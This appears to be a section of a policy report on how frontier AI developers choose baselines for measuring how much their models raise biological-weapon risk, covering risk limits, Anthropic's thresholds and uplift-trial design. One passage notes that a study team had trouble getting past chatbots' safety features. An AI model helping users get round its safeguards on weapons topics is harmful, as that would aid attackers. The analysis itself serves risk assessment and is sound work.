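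OpenAI's best-known decisions of 2026 were to delay work rather than lower safeguards. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes pauses in internal training and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. InfoCom reports that the pause put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, and that OpenAI cited it as an example of the safety choices it makes without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Without that knowledge, OpenAI could not rigorously confirm, as section 4.3 requires, that a competitor's safeguards were weaker.

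## Limits on total risk and reporting against two baselines

A fixed early baseline can require safeguards that no longer prevent attacks, while a current baseline can hide how far the danger has grown. To avoid relying on either one alone, a developer could set a limit on total risk, publish regular assessments of all its models together, or report every result against two baselines.

### Setting a limit on risk

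In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung describe how a developer could use a limit on risk. The developer first sets the maximum acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity. It then models how an AI system's capabilities could lead to that harm, and works out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back under. Those capabilities become its capability thresholds.

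Suppose a company limits the expected damage from novices' attacks to $300 million a year. With the earlier figures of 10 attempts a year and $200 million of damage from each success, the limit allows a success rate of up to 15%. Novices succeed 14% of the time with Model 2, so it needs no extra safeguards, but Model 3, at 20%, needs safeguards that bring the rate down to 15% or less. The company doesn't have to subtract the success rate novices had in 2021 or would have with a competitor's model.

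The same limit can be applied to different dangers. In the earlier example, novices attempt the rarer task once a decade and cause $200 billion of damage if they succeed. For that task, a limit of $300 million a year corresponds to a success rate of only 1.5%.

Koessler and her co-authors add that a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. In 2024 they found no developer with a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. The closest example they mention, which they call a very vague threshold, is a Google principle from 2018 that allowed a material risk of harm only if the company believed the benefits substantially outweighed it.

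They also quote Anthropic's first policy, which was concerned with improvements in ability that would significantly increase the risk "past an unacceptable threshold". This wording combines a relative test with an absolute one, because the model has to increase the risk and the result has to be unacceptable. The baseline for the relative test was search engines and textbooks. Outsiders could not check the absolute test without a figure for "unacceptable".

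### How a baseline can return

A company that adopts a limit on total risk must also decide whose models count toward it. If an open-weight model already brings novices to 27%, the expected damage is $540 million a year before the company releases anything. If the $300 million limit covers everyone's models, the company can never release a model that adds to the risk, but withholding its models does not bring the total under the limit.

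The company could instead count only the harm that its own model causes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests counting harm only if it would not have occurred without the model, which is the usual legal test of causation. Under this test, the company would not count harm by an attacker who would have caused the same harm with the open-weight model. The limit on total risk would then become a comparison with a current baseline.

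Koessler et al. usually prefer to limit the increase in risk when AI worsens an existing danger, so many of the limits they have in mind would need a baseline from the start. They leave the choice of baseline open, including whether to account for competitors' expected models.

If companies include the models they expect rivals to release in the baseline, their predictions can cause those releases. Suppose two companies each have an unreleased model that would raise novices' success rate from 14% to 27%, adding $260 million a year in expected damage. Each expects the other to release in three months, so it counts only the damage before then, which is $65 million. If both find that acceptable, both release, and the success rate stays at 27% after the three months, when neither company has counted the damage.

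Koessler and her co-authors list a competitor's likely release among the strategic considerations that may affect a decision alongside the risk limit. Treating it separately seems better than building it into the risk estimate. The company could still go ahead because of its competitor, but it would have to report the full $260 million.

Many older industries combine a total limit with a comparison by setting two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the British nuclear industry, the upper limit is the one in ten thousand per plant-year mentioned earlier, and the lower limit is a one in a million risk of death, below which risks are broadly acceptable.

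An AI developer could set an upper limit of $600 million a year on expected damage and a lower limit of $50 million. When expected damage was between these limits, the developer would have to adopt safeguards that cost $50 million and prevented $260 million of damage. It would not have to adopt safeguards that prevented no damage because attackers would use an open-weight model instead. Once novices reached 30%, the expected damage would be $600 million, and the developer could not release anything that added to it. The developer would therefore use a current baseline to decide how much protection was worthwhile, and the upper limit would stop small increases from adding up indefinitely.

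### Estimating the risk

A limit on risk works only as well as the company's estimates of that risk. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, these estimates are poor partly because there have been few past incidents and researchers do not understand well how AI systems work or why they fail. Another reason is that the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about malicious actors and weaknesses in society's defences.

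Righetti's estimate for biological attacks, described earlier, had a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year. A limit of 5,000 or 100,000 deaths a year would fall inside that range, so the estimate could not show whether the risk exceeded the limit.

Companies also benefit from low risk estimates. Koessler and her co-authors suggest asking separate assessors about the stages of an attack, such as obtaining a biological agent, producing more of it and releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the result. This reduces deliberate bias, but errors in the same direction still multiply. If an attack has five stages and each has a 60% chance of success, the overall chance is 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%. If every assessor estimates 50% instead, the overall estimate is 3.1%, less than half the true figure.

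Even with good estimates, a company would have to decide how much risk to accept. It could copy another industry's limit, but these vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and her co-authors report acceptable levels from one in a million per year down to one in a hundred billion. The company would also have to choose the period that the limit covers. A limit on harm within 12 months of release suits a company's yearly planning, but a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so the limit would not cover it.

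For these reasons, they recommend that, for now, limits on risk inform decisions without determining them. A company that crossed its limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or carry out deeper tests. Even this modest role would require the company to state a limit and produce an estimate, which outsiders could then criticise.

### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds

A developer can also describe a dangerous level of help without naming a baseline. Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, both took this form in February 2026. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain and deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons, and Anthropic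 reworded it on May 26, 2026.

| | CB-2 from February 2026 | CB-2 from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Significantly help" with making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | Substitute for scarce human expertise, so that a team can complete the whole process |
| Who uses it | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
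| Possible damage | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to or worse than that of COVID-19 |
| Comparison | None stated | Having to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists, for example in a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls the May change a revision to "better track the threat model of concern". In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a public report on that model's abilities and safety, Anthropic instead calls it a clarification of what the threshold had always meant. Thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.8* rejects that description, arguing that the change weakens the policy because the new threshold is strictly harder to reach, since help that does not replace a leading specialist no longer counts.

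The objection is right that the new threshold is harder to meet in the kind of help it requires. A model that halved the time an expert team needed might have helped the team significantly, but it would not have replaced anyone. This matters because Anthropic says in the same system card that it is uncertain how far Opus 4.8 could accelerate groups that already have the expertise. But the new threshold is easier to meet on damage, since it covers weapons about as damaging as COVID-19, while the old one required far greater damage. The 2023 example also stops later models from raising the baseline.

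Anthropic's defence of the change is incomplete. It believes its arguments that earlier models did not cross the old threshold also show that they would not cross the new one, but that would be true even if the new threshold were much harder to reach. To show that it had only clarified the threshold, Anthropic would also have to argue that any model below the new threshold would have been below the old one.

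### Whether "significantly help" contains a baseline

CB-1 still has no stated baseline. On one reading, a model helps novices if they do better with it than they would without it, so whether a model helps depends on the choice of baseline.

"Help" can also mean contributing to an act, even if someone else would have given the same help. A friend who drives a burglar to a house has helped with the burglary even if another friend would have given the same lift. On this reading, Anthropic could not excuse its model by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same help. Anthropic would still need some standard for "significantly", because a model contributes a little even by explaining what a virus is.

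The tests do not show which reading applies. In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic measures uplift against what a well-resourced team could achieve without frontier models, and again gives the best models of 2023 as an example. CB-2 describes such a team, but Anthropic does not say whether the 2023 date also applies to novices under CB-1. Its automated tests for CB-1 instead compare the model's scores with fixed marks, which are the experts' average of 0.221 on one set of virology questions and 0.80 on two long design tasks.

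Like a fixed early baseline, these marks have the advantage of not moving when a competitor releases a better model. But they measure what the model can do alone, not how much a novice gains from it. In its announcement of the February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) admits that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing the tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either.

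Anthropic also uses a comparison in the safeguards it recommends to the whole industry for CB-1. A developer should argue that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using its products or stealing its model. If the comparison includes competitors' unprotected models, weak safeguards could meet this standard. A short note like the one for CB-2 would prevent this.

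Anthropic avoids the problem in one of its two tests for automated AI research. A model passes that test if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. This compares the model with people, so another company's model cannot directly change the result. The approach works less well for CB-1, where the danger is that a novice and a model together can do what neither could do alone.

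### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in addition to a system card for each major model. A system card describes how a new model changes Anthropic's latest risk assessment. A Risk Report covers all the models Anthropic has released, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in an earlier report. For each danger, Anthropic has to assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It also has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

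The difference matters when risk accumulates. If five system cards each reported a small increase, a Risk Report on all five models would still have to account for the total. The company would also have less reason to dispute whether each model had crossed a threshold. In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic says it may analyse that question in less detail if it already has the safeguards the threshold requires.

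Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model between Risk Reports. Under version 3.0, it judged this by comparing the new model with those in the latest Risk Report. Since version 3.3, it has compared the new model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card.

Suppose a Risk Report covers Model 2, at 14%, and "significantly" means 10 points. Under the first rule, Model 4 needs a new analysis because it is 13 points above Model 2. If Anthropic has since analysed Model 3 in a system card, the second rule compares Model 4 with Model 3 instead. The difference is 7 points, so that rule does not require a new analysis. A series of small improvements could therefore avoid the requirement altogether, although the next regular Risk Report should include them within six months.

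Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that the Risk Reports "quantify risk" across its deployed models, but the policy does not require a numerical estimate or set a level of risk that would stop a release. The Opus 4.8 system card, for example, describes the remaining catastrophic risk under CB-1 as "very low but not negligible", which readers can't compare with a limit of one in a million.

Anthropic also decides for itself whether the assessment is adequate, through its chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. It requires an outside review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. In February 2026, Anthropic said its models did not yet require outside review, though it was running pilots.

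Even a complete Risk Report would cover only one company. Adding up the risks in several companies' reports would not give the industry's total risk, because the risks added by similar models overlap and attackers can combine different models. Someone with access to all the companies' evidence would have to assess the models together.

### Reporting against an early and a current baseline

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state their baseline, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk from AI by the time it becomes unacceptable.

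The second recommendation would let readers estimate uplift from a different baseline if the company reported the success rates it measured, the tools each group used and its assumptions about attackers. Some of these details might help attackers, so the company might have to give them to a regulator or an outside reviewer instead of publishing them.

The third recommendation requires a threshold for action and enough time to act. Suppose the industry decides that novices' success rate must not exceed 30%, the rate is rising by 1 percentage point a month, and stronger safeguards take six months to build. Work on the safeguards has to start when the rate reaches 24%. If most of the risk comes from open-weight models, developers would have to start even earlier, because they cannot add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded.

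Ziosi and colleagues divide the open problems in managing AI risk into those where experts lack a consensus, those where AI developers' practices conflict with established risk management, and those where everyone agrees on what to do but companies do not do it. The baseline problem arguably has elements of all three. Researchers disagree about which baseline is right. The safety standard that Ziosi and colleagues prioritize defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, not by an increase over other products. Few people would object to stating the baseline, but many developers do not state it.

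Ziosi and colleagues place the choice of risk criteria in the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risk. Developers should choose their baselines then too. Otherwise, a developer could measure its model against both and then rely on whichever made the uplift look smaller.

Reporting both results would at least show where the danger comes from.

| Rise since 2021 | Rise over present tools | What this suggests |
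|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | The task is still about as hard for novices as it was in 2021 |
| Large | Large | The release itself would add much of the danger |
| Large | Small | The danger has grown, mostly because of tools that attackers already have |

A small rise since 2021 with a large rise over present tools would be surprising, because present tools normally include everything available in 2021, so novices should do at least as well with them. This could happen if attackers had lost access to something useful, or if one of the measurements was wrong.

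Reporting both results does not resolve the disputed case in the third row of the table. A company could require stronger safeguards if either rise exceeded 10 points, but the rise since 2021 is normally the larger, so this rule would lead to the same decisions as using the early baseline alone. Requiring both rises to exceed 10 points would lead to the same decisions as using the current baseline alone. If both baselines have the same limit, adding the second would give readers more information but would not change any decision.

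The company would therefore need a different limit for each baseline. It might require stronger safeguards for a rise of 6 points over present tools or 20 points since 2021. If each release added 3 points, every release would stay under the first limit, but the seventh would pass the second, with a total rise of 21 points. The company would still have to justify both limits and decide what to do once the total passed 20 points and every later model needed the same safeguards.

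Anthropic already combines two comparisons in its other test for automated AI research, which requires progress to be twice as fast as both the past pace and the pace expected without much help from AI. Anthropic counts the pace as doubled when two years of normal progress occur in one year. If normal progress is ninefold a year, a doubled pace is 81-fold.

These two comparisons can give different answers. Suppose progress used to be ninefold a year but would now be only threefold without AI, perhaps because companies had stopped adding computing power so quickly. If AI kept progress at ninefold, it would have doubled the pace Anthropic expected without it, because ninefold is two years of threefold progress (3 × 3 = 9). But progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic says it would not regard the threshold as crossed then, because the slowdown from other causes might continue to offset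 the acceleration from AI. This is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but it would be a poor way to measure how much of the research AI was doing.

An uplift study with two baselines would need three groups: one with early tools, one with present tools, and one with present tools and the new model. In the earlier example, detecting Model 3's 6-point rise over Model 2 took about 600 people in each group, so most of the cost would come from the comparison with present tools. The group with early tools could be much smaller, but its members would have to work without the AI that many of them now use every day.

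## Can an early baseline still be measured? Control groups in uplift studies

A safety framework can name any year as its baseline, but the actual baseline in an uplift study is the control group with the tools it has. If the framework specifies 2021 tools but the control group uses the 2026 web, the study measures uplift over the 2026 web.

The label "uplift study" doesn't identify the baseline a study used. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids it as a main term because the label doesn't specify the study's design, the quantity researchers want to estimate, or the direction of the effect. To interpret a result, readers need to know who was in the control group, what they could use, and when.

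### Internet-only control groups in 2024

Two studies published in January 2024 compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 people with at least one university biology course. They answered research questions about five stages of creating a biological threat but did no laboratory work. Half of each group could use online databases, articles and search engines. The other half also had GPT-4, and the biologists' version didn't refuse dangerous questions. Everyone worked in supervised sessions of up to five hours, and the graders didn't know who had used the model.

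With GPT-4, mean accuracy on a 10-point scale was 0.88 points higher for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and a study of this size could detect only very large effects. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift. It also noted that participants found dangerous information online more easily than the researchers had expected, so the difference may have been small partly because the baseline was already high.

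In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams playing attackers to plan a biological attack. Teams had up to seven weeks, and each member could work at most 80 hours. Some teams had the internet and a language model, and others had only the internet. Experts scored the plans for feasibility. RAND, which published the study, reported that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of such an attack. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) review public uplift studies and propose better methods. They put the score of plans made with a model at 0.94 times the score of plans made without one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

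The teams differed more than their tools did. According to Walsh (2024), RAND added a team partway through the study that had a lot of experience with language models, because some of the others were struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features. That team scored almost twice as high on average as the corresponding teams. The baseline therefore depends on the people in the control group as well as their tools. With only a handful of teams in each group, one unusually skilled team could hide a real uplift or create the appearance of one.

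Both control groups represent access to roughly the public web of 2023, without a chatbot. This is close to the "2023-level online resources" that Anthropic later wrote into its policy. Nobody can now repeat the comparison under the same conditions.

### Anthropic's trials of several models

In May 2025, Anthropic published a trial for Claude Opus 4 in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some without a model and others with one of three Claude models. The November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 also compares three models, on a virus-reconstruction task. Vaccaro and colleagues report each result as the ratio of the score with the model to the score of people without one. Dividing a newer model's ratio by an older model's gives the result with the older model as the baseline, provided both models had the same control group.

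| Task and model | Compared with people who had no model | Compared with people who had Claude 3.7 Sonnet (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition plan, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Acquisition plan, Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Acquisition plan, Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Virus reconstruction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Virus reconstruction, Claude Opus 4 | 1.82 | 1.38 |
| Virus reconstruction, Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.97 | 1.49 |

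People with Opus 4.5 scored almost twice as high as people with no model, but only 8% higher than people with Opus 4 (1.97 ÷ 1.82 ≈ 1.08). If Anthropic had used Opus 4 as the baseline, it would have found a small gain in the same data.

The ratios are hard to interpret precisely. In the acquisition trial, only the result for Opus 4 was statistically significant, and according to Vaccaro and colleagues, Anthropic did not report the number of participants in either trial. An earlier Anthropic trial on acquisition plans had found a significant ratio of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the Opus 4 trial found 1.5 for the same model. The difference probably comes from the participants, the exact task, the scoring or chance. Two control groups a few months apart may therefore not be interchangeable, even within one company.

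### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of hands-on laboratory work rather than written plans. The 153 participants, recruited in the Boston area, were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. From June to August 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks, which used harmless materials but together resembled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave safety training but no technical instruction.

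The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, YouTube, scientific databases, preprints and online textbooks. They could read discussion forums but not post on them, and they had no email or messaging. The researchers blocked all the AI tools they knew of, including the AI summaries on search pages. The other 77 people had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

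The main measure was whether a participant completed all three of the core tasks. Five people in the control group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) did so. Uplift was therefore −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.9 to +6.9. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the control group's was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A rise of 10 points therefore looks unlikely, but the trial does not rule out that AI doubled a novice's small chance of success.

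Other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants completed the cell culture task, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059). The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a model to the combined results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

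Researchers have to estimate the baseline before they can decide how many people to recruit. In this trial, they assumed that 18.8% of the control group would complete the core tasks, and the specialists and forecasters they surveyed expected 12%. The actual figure was 6.6%, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

This control group represents a baseline of mid-2025 tools without AI. Its members had four more years of videos, papers and protocols than people had in 2021. They also had a fully equipped laboratory, which attackers in either year would have to find for themselves.

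### Novices working at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect with a similar baseline. Ten people without a science background answered written biology questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, with a scientific or technical background and programming experience, did longer coding tasks and either had AI throughout or never had it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those working without AI could use ordinary sources, including web search, but had to search through a tab that leaves out AI summaries.

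AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a gain of about 12 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. The ratio of the two percentages is about 3.4.

Participants did better with AI on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was a long virology problem for which the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper. People without AI scored 58% and people with AI scored 53%, which Zhang and colleagues treat as about equal. They suspect that the paper removed the need to search the literature, where AI would have helped. A single document may therefore have raised the baseline enough to remove the uplift, but the evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

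Both studies used models from around mid-2025 and control groups with access to the web of that time, so the baseline date can't explain why their results differ so much. The difference probably comes from the tasks, since Zhang and colleagues measured answers and code, while Hong and colleagues measured laboratory work with cells and DNA. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because video conveys manual technique better than text.

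### Whether "internet only" still means no AI

In 2023, researchers could keep most AI out of a control group by banning chatbots. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that AI now also reaches people through search engines and AI-generated text on ordinary websites. It adds that members of a control group, unlike patients in a drug trial, can often get the treatment at home, since anyone can use a commercial chatbot.

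The two 2026 studies handled this differently. Hong and colleagues supplied the laptops and phones, blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, and forbade participants to study the tasks at home. In a final survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted using AI, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Excluding them did not change any conclusion, but others may have used AI without admitting it.

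Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust. Their platform recorded every use of the models it provided, but they could not rule out that participants used other AI tools elsewhere. They argue that cheating was unlikely because most of those answering written questions were on-site staff paid by the hour, with no performance bonus.

A simple formula shows how much secret use matters. If a share *c* of the control group gets the full benefit of the model, then

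*measured uplift = (1 − c) × true uplift*

In the earlier example, a model raises the success rate from 5% to 35%, a true uplift of 30 points. If 5% of the control group used the model fully, roughly the share that admitted any use in the laboratory trial, the measured uplift would be 28.5 points. If half did, it would be 15 points. A few violations therefore barely change the result, but the study would be nearly worthless if most control participants routinely asked a chatbot in the evening.

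AI-written text is harder to exclude because it looks like any other text on the web. Blocking chatbots does not remove articles written with them or forum answers copied from them. Researchers could limit the control group to a list of approved sites, but real novices search more widely, so the list would make the baseline less realistic.

Most of these leaks raise the control group's results and so make the model look safer than it is. AI-written text could lower those results if it is wrong. In the laboratory trial, models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and a novice who found similar advice on a web page might have done worse than one who found nothing.

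### Participants who already use AI

Even if researchers could remove all AI from the web, they could not recreate a control group from 2021, because many people have since used AI. Hong and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT by mid-2025, about twice the share in 2023. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* assumes that most such studies will recruit college students, who are likely to be familiar with AI systems already.

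This experience could raise or lower the baseline. People who have learned some biology from a chatbot might do better without AI than similar people did in 2021, while those who have stopped searching and reading for themselves might do worse, which would lead the study to overstate the uplift. The laboratory trial does not clearly show either effect. In the control group, people with more experience of language models had somewhat better odds of completing the cell culture task, but the result is also consistent with no difference (odds ratio 1.35, 95% interval 0.84 to 2.17).

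METR (2026) met a more serious problem in software development, where many professionals no longer want to work without AI. From August 2025, it paid 57 experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects. The developers submitted each task in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

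An invented example shows how this distorts the result. A developer has ten tasks. AI would cut six of them from 5 hours each to 4, and the other four from 10 hours each to 2. Over all ten, AI would reduce the total from 70 hours to 32, a saving of 54%. If the developer submits only the first six, the study leaves out the tasks on which AI helps most and measures a reduction from 30 hours to 24, a saving of 20%.

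METR's own figures are ambiguous for this reason. In its first study, from early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the second, developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have deterred developers, but it believes that higher expectations of AI were the main deterrent.

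The problem is smaller for novices in a laboratory, who are not used to doing such work with AI. Hong and colleagues also assigned the tasks themselves, so participants could not hold back those best suited to AI. Attendance was almost identical, with 64 people in each group coming to at least 35 of the 39 sessions. But the researchers excluded anyone who refused random assignment, so the trial would not have included people unwilling to spend eight weeks without AI.

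Trials with professionals are likely to resemble METR's. A study of cyberattacks would need skilled programmers, and a study of Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons would need experienced scientists. If the people who gain most from AI refuse to join the control group, the study will understate uplift for some of the most dangerous users.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, as well as fixed tasks that every participant does. It could also assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part because they could lose AI for all their work. Shorter experiments would suit questions that people can answer in a day, but not laboratory work, where novices may need weeks to succeed at all.

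### The methods of Vaccaro and colleagues

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. People in the first group should still have web search and other ordinary tools, so that the study doesn't understate what they can do. This baseline is the present world without frontier AI, not the world at a fixed date, so it has the problems with search engines and AI-written text described above.

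Testing the AI alone helps show whether users are getting the most out of it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the best models working alone outscored novices with AI on most sets of tasks, so someone better at using the models might gain more than the measured uplift. A test of the AI alone also needs no human participants, so researchers can repeat it years later under nearly the same conditions. It can't replace the control group, though, because it doesn't measure uplift.

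Their main measure of uplift is the ratio in the earlier table. They suggest planning studies to detect the smallest ratio that would cause concern, and give 5 as an example. That limit can be lenient: if people succeed 5% of the time without the model, they would have to succeed 25% of the time with it to reach the limit. Any limit on a ratio also becomes impossible to reach when the baseline is high enough, which for a ratio of 5 means above 20%.

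Vaccaro and colleagues treat the ratio as infinite if people never succeed without the model, and regard this as a warning that the model has created a new ability. But a small control group can score zero by chance. If none of 25 people succeed, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 11%. Researchers would need a much larger control group to conclude that the task was impossible without AI.

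They also want studies to have a 95% chance of detecting the effect of concern, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. By the standard formula, detecting a rise from 5% to 25% would take about 80 people in each group, close to the size of the laboratory trial. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 720 in each group, so a company that considers a doubling dangerous would need a trial nine times as large as it would if it were worried only about a fivefold increase.

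If a study finds no significant difference, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing whether the effect is small enough to be acceptable. In the laboratory trial, the upper end of the interval was a ratio of 2.62, so the result is good evidence against a fivefold increase but not against a doubling. Reporting which increases the result rules out is more informative than reporting that AI had no significant effect.

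To avoid running a large trial for every model, they propose predicting uplift from automated tests:

*predicted uplift = β₁ × (score on test 1) + β₂ × (score on test 2) + …*

Researchers would choose the weights, β, to fit the results of earlier trials. They would then run a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction crossed a limit. This could reduce the need for new control groups, because the predictions would use the baselines from the earlier trials. But the review by Vaccaro and colleagues contains only nine ratios, too few to choose several weights reliably, and they come from five publications with different tasks and scoring. The laboratory trial is another reason for caution, because its participants gained little on the main measure from models that did very well on written biology tests.

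### Ways to preserve or recreate an old baseline

A developer committed to a 2021 baseline could restrict the control group to an offline copy of the web from that year. The copy would exclude later AI-written pages, and participants could not open a chatbot during the session. Several studies could use the same copy, so the information available to their control groups would stay constant.

The copy would be incomplete, however. It would need working search and the videos that participants in the laboratory trial found so useful. If it lacked things that people could find in 2021, the control group would do too badly and the study would overstate the uplift. That error is on the side of caution, but it could lead a company to restrict a model unnecessarily. A control group in 2026 would also have 2026 laboratory equipment and habits formed with AI, which a frozen web would not change.

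Reusing the results of an earlier control group is cheaper. A company could give the tasks from the laboratory trial to novices with a new model, then compare their results with the 5 successes among 76 people in 2025. By the standard method for small samples, the true success rate for that control group is probably between 2.8% and 14.5%. If 20% of novices succeeded with the new model, its uplift could be anywhere from about 6 to 17 points because of uncertainty about the baseline alone, which would be inconclusive for a company with a threshold of 10 points.

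The same error would carry over to every later model. If the 2025 group had been unusually weak, each new model would appear to add more than it did. Comparisons between the later models would still be valid because the error would cancel out.

Results from an old control group are useful only if the new trial closely matches the old one in its tasks, participants, equipment, time and scoring. Hong and colleagues lowered the standard for success on one task after the trial but before learning who had been in which group, so a later study would have to use the lower standard. For security reasons, OpenAI did not publish the tasks or detailed marking scheme from its GPT-4 study, so other companies can't reuse that control group without its help. If tasks are published, though, participants may find them online, as some did with questions from two public tests in the study by Zhang and colleagues.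 A future model might also have seen the answers in training.

A third option is to give the control group an old AI model. People who refuse to work without AI might accept an older version, and a developer that keeps a model's weights can run the same model years later. A model from 2023 may also be close to a baseline without AI, at least for biology, because the OpenAI and RAND studies found no significant uplift from models of that time. Neither study was large enough to rule out a moderate effect. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons already gives this baseline as an example.

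An old model does not fully recreate the baseline of its year. People have become better at using AI, so they may get more from a 2023 model now than they did in 2023. This would raise the baseline and reduce the measured uplift. Outside researchers may also lack access to an old closed model, although they could use an open-weight model from the same period.

Old models are perhaps most useful for checking whether trials are comparable. Anthropic included Claude 3.7 Sonnet in several trials, and its uplift ratio on acquisition plans fell from 2.1 in one trial to 1.5 in a later one. Without that repeated model, a reader might have compared the two trials and attributed the whole difference to the newer models. Including one old model and one group without AI in every trial would let researchers see how both the models and the trials changed.

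For biology, a control group with today's tools but no AI is probably a good enough substitute for a 2021 baseline. In the invented example above, better search, protocols and equipment raised novices' success rate without AI from 5% in 2021 to 8% today. A trial would need more than 1,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that 3-point difference. If the real change is similar, it is smaller than the uncertainty in any trial of realistic size. The substitute is weaker for cybersecurity, where ordinary tools may have changed more and the people a study needs are the least willing to give up AI.

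## Has the baseline decided any release?

A developer has to decide how to protect a new model even without a control group that matches the baseline. OpenAI and Anthropic explain these decisions in the system cards they publish with their models. The last column of the table below is an inference from the evidence and reasons they give.

| Model and danger | Baseline named | Decision | Would the other baseline have changed it? (inference) |
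|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, known weapons (May 2025) | Tools of 2023 | Stronger safeguards, as a precaution | Probably not, because Anthropic had already planned them |
| ChatGPT agent, known biological threats (July 2025) | Tools of 2021 | High, as a precaution | Quite possibly, because it was only slightly better than OpenAI's earlier models |
| Claude Mythos Preview, known weapons (April 2026) | None in the policy, tools of 2023 in the system card | Stronger safeguards, though Anthropic was unsure the model had crossed the threshold | Probably not, because Anthropic already used them on similar models |
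| Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, novel weapons (April to September 2026) | Tools or AI models of 2023 | Threshold not crossed | No, because a current baseline would be harder to exceed |
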